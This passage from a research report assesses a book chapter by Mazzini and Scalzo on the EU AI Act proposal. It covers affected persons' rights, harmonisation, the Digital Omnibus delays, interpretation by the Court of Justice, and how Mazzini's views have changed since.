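Cserne and colleagues also fear that member states could not write legitimate policies and values into rules for systems outside the high-risk category, where the proposal itself requires very little.

The drafters wanted much of this effect. In recital 1 (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*), they present the free movement of AI-based goods and services as a way of "preventing Member States from imposing restrictions" on them. Differing national rules cost companies money, which is a good reason for common rules on selling AI but a weaker one for limiting how a public authority uses AI in its own offices. Rules on such use seldom stop anyone from selling the software.

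The adopted Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and allow collective agreements that do so. A state could restrict software that monitors warehouse staff, for example. It is less clear that it could use the same clause to protect job applicants, who do not yet work for the employer. Member states may also pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification. There is no equivalent clause for low-risk systems in general, so much of the original objection still applies.

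### The people affected

The applicant has the most at stake in a recruitment system but has no role in the proposal. Cserne and colleagues call this person the "AI subject" and observe that the proposal considers such people only in the disclosure duties of Article 52. Merely knowing that a system exists gives people little to act on. Under Article 13 the employer must receive information that allows it to interpret the system's output, and Cserne and colleagues ask why the employer does not owe the applicant something similar.

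Mazzini and Scalzo propose a set of rights modelled partly on the GDPR. People could learn the logic behind a system, see its logs and error rates, object to its use and contest its results. They could also complain to an authority, be told about serious incidents and ask an organisation to act for them.

The drafters answer in the memorandum that documentation, traceability and strong checks after sale would make effective redress possible. Other laws already gave people rights, and a second set might have overlapped with them. But redress would depend on someone examining the technical documentation. The provider would not have had to show it to an applicant, and the proposal gave the applicant no right to complain to the authority that could demand it. Cserne and colleagues also doubted that authorities with limited resources could properly check a system built on self-assessment.

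The adopted Act meets some of these demands. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been breached may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Article 86 applies to decisions that deployers base on most kinds of Annex III system. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

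This helps a rejected applicant, but only modestly. The applicant may learn that a low score for work experience decided the outcome, but does not get access to logs or error rates, and the Act contains no general right to object or to contest the result.

### Can product safety methods protect rights?

In their working paper *The EU AI act*, Almada and Petit (2023) called the draft law a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights protection. They warned that the combination could fail if it ignored the structural differences between these two legal traditions, and they took the same view of the adopted law in their journal article *The EU AI Act* (2025). They draw on three themes from the study of law and technology: technology changes faster than law, a law's means may not suit its ends, and institutions tend to keep doing what they are used to. They see a risk that the law will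 deliver too little of both safety and rights.

Product safety law accepts a certain level of risk, so a lift can pass even though a few lifts of its type will eventually fail. This approach is poorly suited to protecting rights, which belong to each person. If the recruitment program rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she has suffered discrimination even if it treats everyone else fairly. Whether unequal treatment is justified can also depend on the job and the employer's reasons, which the provider does not know when it signs its declaration of conformity.

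Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add a constitutional problem. EU law limits the Commission's power to delegate rule-making to private bodies, and the Court of Justice has begun to scrutinise private standards bodies. If these bodies decide questions of fundamental rights through harmonised standards, the delegation becomes easier to challenge as unlawful.

The drafters can reply that courts, equality bodies and data protection authorities would still decide whether an employer has discriminated, with better records than before, and that a conformity assessment was never meant to settle this. This defence is sound as long as judges and employers do not take the CE mark as proof that a system is fair. It does not address harms that depend on the setting, because the proposal requires only police and similar authorities using live biometric identification to weigh the effects on rights in a particular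 place.

Article 27 of the adopted Act partly does this. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the impact on fundamental rights. Deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and how they will respond. A city that uses a program to rank applicants for a teaching post must carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same program does not have to. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment, which saves work but could encourage them to treat discrimination as a question of data handling.

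### The Digital Omnibus

Many of these duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

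The delay includes Articles 25 to 27, so the employer with the email sorter has no provider duties under the Act until December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the rights to complain and to receive an explanation. But the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, so that right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

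Systems already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under the recitals, the exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An employer that begins ranking applicants with the email sorter in 2027 might therefore argue that it can continue for years without a provider's duties.

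The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product can be high-risk. The earlier definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that groups lift calls to save energy is normally not a safety component, but it would be one if a fault could move the lift while the doors are open. The change helps manufacturers with harmless features, but they still have to analyse what happens when those features fail.

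Manufacturers had also complained of having to satisfy two laws at once. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law in Section A already protects people at least as well as the Act. The matching AI duties can then be limited, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

For machinery, Parliament and the Council went further and moved the machinery law from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's provisions on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting. The deployer's duties in Article 26 are not on the list, so a factory that runs AI-controlled machinery will have to look mainly to workplace safety law for its obligations.

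## How scholars cite the chapter and what weight it carries

### One outside citation

Only one work by other scholars is known to cite the chapter. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) cites it for a single statement, that no jurisdiction had proposed a general law on AI before the EU did so in April 2021. A Commission press release would have supported that statement equally well. No known citation relies on Mazzini and Scalzo's inside knowledge of what the drafters intended, and none disputes the chapter's views. Mazzini also refers to the chapter in his own article with Bagni.

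One citation is too few to show how scholars in general treat the chapter. There are probably more, since citation indexes cover chapters in Italian conference volumes poorly. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, have probably read the chapter, since several of them wrote the 2023 paper on explainable AI with Mazzini and Scalzo.

Lewis and colleagues cite the chapter as part of a 2023 volume edited by Camardi, *La via europea per l'Intelligenza artificiale*. The 2021 Venice conference had the same title, so the book is almost certainly its proceedings.

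Lewis and colleagues then describe the proposal as modelled on the New Legislative Framework. For this they cite the "Blue Guide", the Commission's official handbook on product rules, though the drafters would have been a good source. The drafters' intentions in 2021 matter little to the paper's main argument, which is that nobody yet knows how to apply much of the Act, and that authorities, companies and courts will have to learn by applying it.

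Two legal articles that interpret the law closely do not cite the chapter. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed Article 9 of the proposal, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks. He may have written too early to know the chapter. Baldini (2025), in *I confini del diritto dell’Unione nella regolazione dell’IA*, had more opportunity to cite it, since he was writing in Italian two years after the book came out. He asked how far the Act stops member states from making their own AI rules, which depends partly on what the legislators were trying to do. He looked for the answer in the Act's articles and recitals, the treaties, and the Commission's impact assessment of the proposal.

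Baldini cites Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius for the point that the Act fully harmonises the marketing of AI. The argument is theirs, including the example of a national limit on carbon footprints, and the discussion of stricter national rules above wrongly credits it to Mazzini and Scalzo. This report also wrongly credits Mazzini and Scalzo above with the list of new rights for people affected by AI, which comes from critics of the proposal, apparently Cserne and colleagues.

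### How the Court of Justice reads a law

The Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. It considers a provision's wording, its context and the purpose of the law it belongs to. The wording of an EU law is harder to establish than that of most countries' laws, because it exists in 24 languages and every version is equally authentic. When the versions differ, the Court relies more on context and purpose, but purpose cannot override clear wording.

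The Court may also look at how a provision came about, usually to confirm a reading reached by other means. Schuett names the same four methods (literal, systematic, teleological and historical) and refers readers to a 2013 paper by Koen Lenaerts, a judge who later became the Court's president, and José Gutiérrez-Fons.

Schuett applies these methods to Article 9, under which providers must identify "known and foreseeable risks". The proposal defines none of these words. If "known" meant what a company actually knew, a company could escape its duty by not looking. Schuett therefore reads it as what the company could find out with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. For "foreseeable", he suggests that the effort required should grow with the possible harm. He bases both readings on the law's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article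 9 does not specify who must set up the risk management system, but the context makes this clear, because Article 16 gives the duty to providers.

Baldini applies similar methods to an Italian law of September 2025, which forbids members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers, to rely exclusively on AI for their services and requires them to tell clients when they use it. Baldini concludes from the text of the adopted Act that it fully harmonises the sale of AI but only parts of its use. Although Article 1 lays down harmonised rules for both, which suggests that Italy cannot add its own, it mentions harmonised transparency rules only for "certain" systems.

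Baldini reads the Act as compatible with the ban on relying exclusively on AI, although Italy would still have to justify the ban under the treaty rules on free movement. The duty to inform clients is harder to defend. Article 50(6) preserves national transparency duties for deployers, but Baldini thinks it covers only the kinds of system listed in Article 50, such as those that produce deepfakes, while the Italian duty covers all AI. He adds that the Act very probably leaves member states more room than the legislators intended, and if he is right, even perfect evidence of the drafters' intention would not remove that room.

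Baldini also expects the Court to favour the internal market over fundamental rights when it interprets the Act, because the Court reads laws in line with their treaty basis and the Act's main basis is Article 114 TFEU. He compares the Act to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which also had a market basis. In 2008 the Court still gave data protection fairly modest weight against other interests. It became much more protective after the Lisbon Treaty introduced a separate basis for data protection in 2009, notably in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment on search results.

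The comparison partly undermines his prediction. *Google Spain* still concerned the 1995 directive, whose text and market basis had not changed, but the constitutional setting had, in part because the Charter of Fundamental Rights was now binding. The Court may therefore read the AI Act more protectively than its legal basis suggests, and may depart from what the drafters expected.

### Where the chapter ranks

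The articles of the adopted Act carry the most weight because they are the binding law. The recitals come next. Parliament and the Council adopted them with the articles, so they are good evidence of purpose, but the Court does not let a recital contradict an article. The explanatory memorandum and the impact assessment are official documents, but they are weaker evidence because they explain only the Commission's draft. The negotiating positions of Parliament and the Council can be more useful where they changed the text.

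The chapter ranks below all of these. The commissioners adopted the memorandum collectively, whereas no institution adopted the chapter. In *Antonissen* (1991), the Court refused to use a declaration about jobseekers that the Council had recorded in its minutes when adopting the legislation, because nothing in the wording of the law referred to it. If the Court can disregard a statement by the legislator itself when interpreting a law, it is unlikely to give much weight to a book chapter by two officials.

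The chapter could still influence a case indirectly. The Court's judgments almost never cite academic writing, but its advocates general, who give independent opinions in many cases, often do. Lawyers and national judges can also use the chapter's arguments. The weight of each argument depends on how well it fits the text of the Act.

### What a drafter can add

Outsiders have to guess at things a law's drafters know, as Schuett did twice with Article 9. He noticed that one paragraph referred to the testing of "AI systems" while the rest of the article was about high-risk systems, and he took this for a drafting mistake. He also thought that the risk management process "seems to be inspired by" ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, so he borrowed many of its definitions. The drafters could have confirmed or corrected both guesses. Confirming the second would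 be valuable because it would give companies a reason to use an existing guide to interpret undefined terms.

Such knowledge has limits, however, because many people work on a proposal before the commissioners adopt it, and two officials may not know why colleagues elsewhere insisted on a phrase. Officials who publish about their work usually give personal views, which do not bind the Commission. Mazzini and Scalzo also had an interest in making the draft look coherent, since they were explaining it while Parliament and the Council were deciding whether to change it. They could be honest and still give more space to the reasons for a choice than to the doubts about it.

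The biggest problem is that the law changed. The paragraph that Schuett thought contained a mistake is no longer in the Act. The adopted Article 9 also limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, a limit that began in the Council. An explanation of the 2021 article would therefore make the duty seem broader than it is.

The weight the chapter deserves therefore varies by concept. It is a poor guide to the adopted definition of an AI system, which has a different structure and comes largely from the OECD. It is a better guide to intended purpose, whose definition hardly changed, and to why the law puts most duties on the provider, since the final Act kept that choice.

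Even on intended purpose, the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems now carry more authority than the chapter, and they explain the concept in detail. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, they cover systems that providers present as suitable for many settings without defining the permitted uses. The guidelines do not bind the Court either, but they state the Commission's current position on the adopted text, and market surveillance authorities are likely to follow them.

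The chapter is most useful to historians of the law and to anyone asking whether a later amendment fits the original design. A lawyer would be unwise to rely on it in a dispute about a company's current obligations unless the wording it explains is still in force.

### What Mazzini has said since

Mazzini discussed several of the same concepts with Sampsa Samila of IESE, a business school, in the summer of 2024. IESE Insight published the edited interview as *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Comparing it with the proposal's memorandum, which gives the official reasoning of 2021, is the best way to tell whether his views had changed.

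In the interview, Mazzini described the same problem with defining AI as the memorandum did. A law has to make clear which technologies it covers, but even experts do not agree on what AI is, and the technology keeps changing. The proposal's list of techniques had been dropped by 2024, and Mazzini did not defend it. He pointed out that under the EU's constitutional rules the legislature must decide the essential elements of a law, although the executive can act faster. He expected the tension between certainty and flexibility to remain, "in some respects, an unsolved issue".

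In the interview, his third risk category was risk from a lack of transparency, whereas the memorandum's was low or minimal risk. This is probably only a change of presentation, since the proposal already contained the disclosure duties. He still defended the use of standards, because a law that leaves out technical detail lets developers find their own ways to meet its requirements.

General-purpose AI required a bigger adjustment. Mazzini acknowledged that the first proposal did not cover foundation models. Once Parliament and the Council wanted rules for them, he said, the negotiators had to decide very quickly which models posed a systemic risk. Influenced by a US executive order of October 2023, they chose the amount of computation used in training as "the only somewhat clear criterion". He argued that the amount of computation partly reflects both a model's size and the amount of its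 training data, and stressed that the Commission can change the threshold. He defended the threshold on practical grounds and did not say that classifying by intended purpose had been wrong.

Mazzini was more critical of how the law treats small providers. The proposal's definition of a provider covers both start-ups and multinationals, though the proposal includes some support for smaller firms. In the interview, he was not sure that the legislators had found the right balance, and he thought a bolder law might have exempted some companies from certain rules until they reached a given size. That would lower costs for start-ups, but it fits badly with the product safety model, since a small firm's software can do as much harm as a large one's.

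Mazzini's view has changed most clearly on the choice of one law for all sectors. His 2023 article with Bagni explained the reasons for that choice. *Sentencing the Brussels Effect* (Mahari and Mazzini, 2025), a study of AI in criminal sentencing, emphasises its drawbacks. Mahari and Mazzini find that the Act may ban some sentencing tools, such as those that predict crime from profiling alone, and will treat most others as high-risk. In their view, the rules for both categories leave considerable legal uncertainty and raise doubts about whether the policy is coherent. They see a tension between horizontal legislation and the needs of particular sectors, and advise other jurisdictions to study the Act's shortcomings before copying it.

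This is only a partial reversal. Mahari and Mazzini call the Act a crucial precedent, and they assess the adopted text. The 2021 proposal did not ban predicting crime from profiling alone, so Mazzini's draft did not create the difficulty of telling banned sentencing tools from permitted ones. But the draft put the justice system and credit scoring under the same general requirements, and the article's criticism of horizontal rules applies to that choice too. His move from the Commission to research may have made it easier for him to criticise the law in public.
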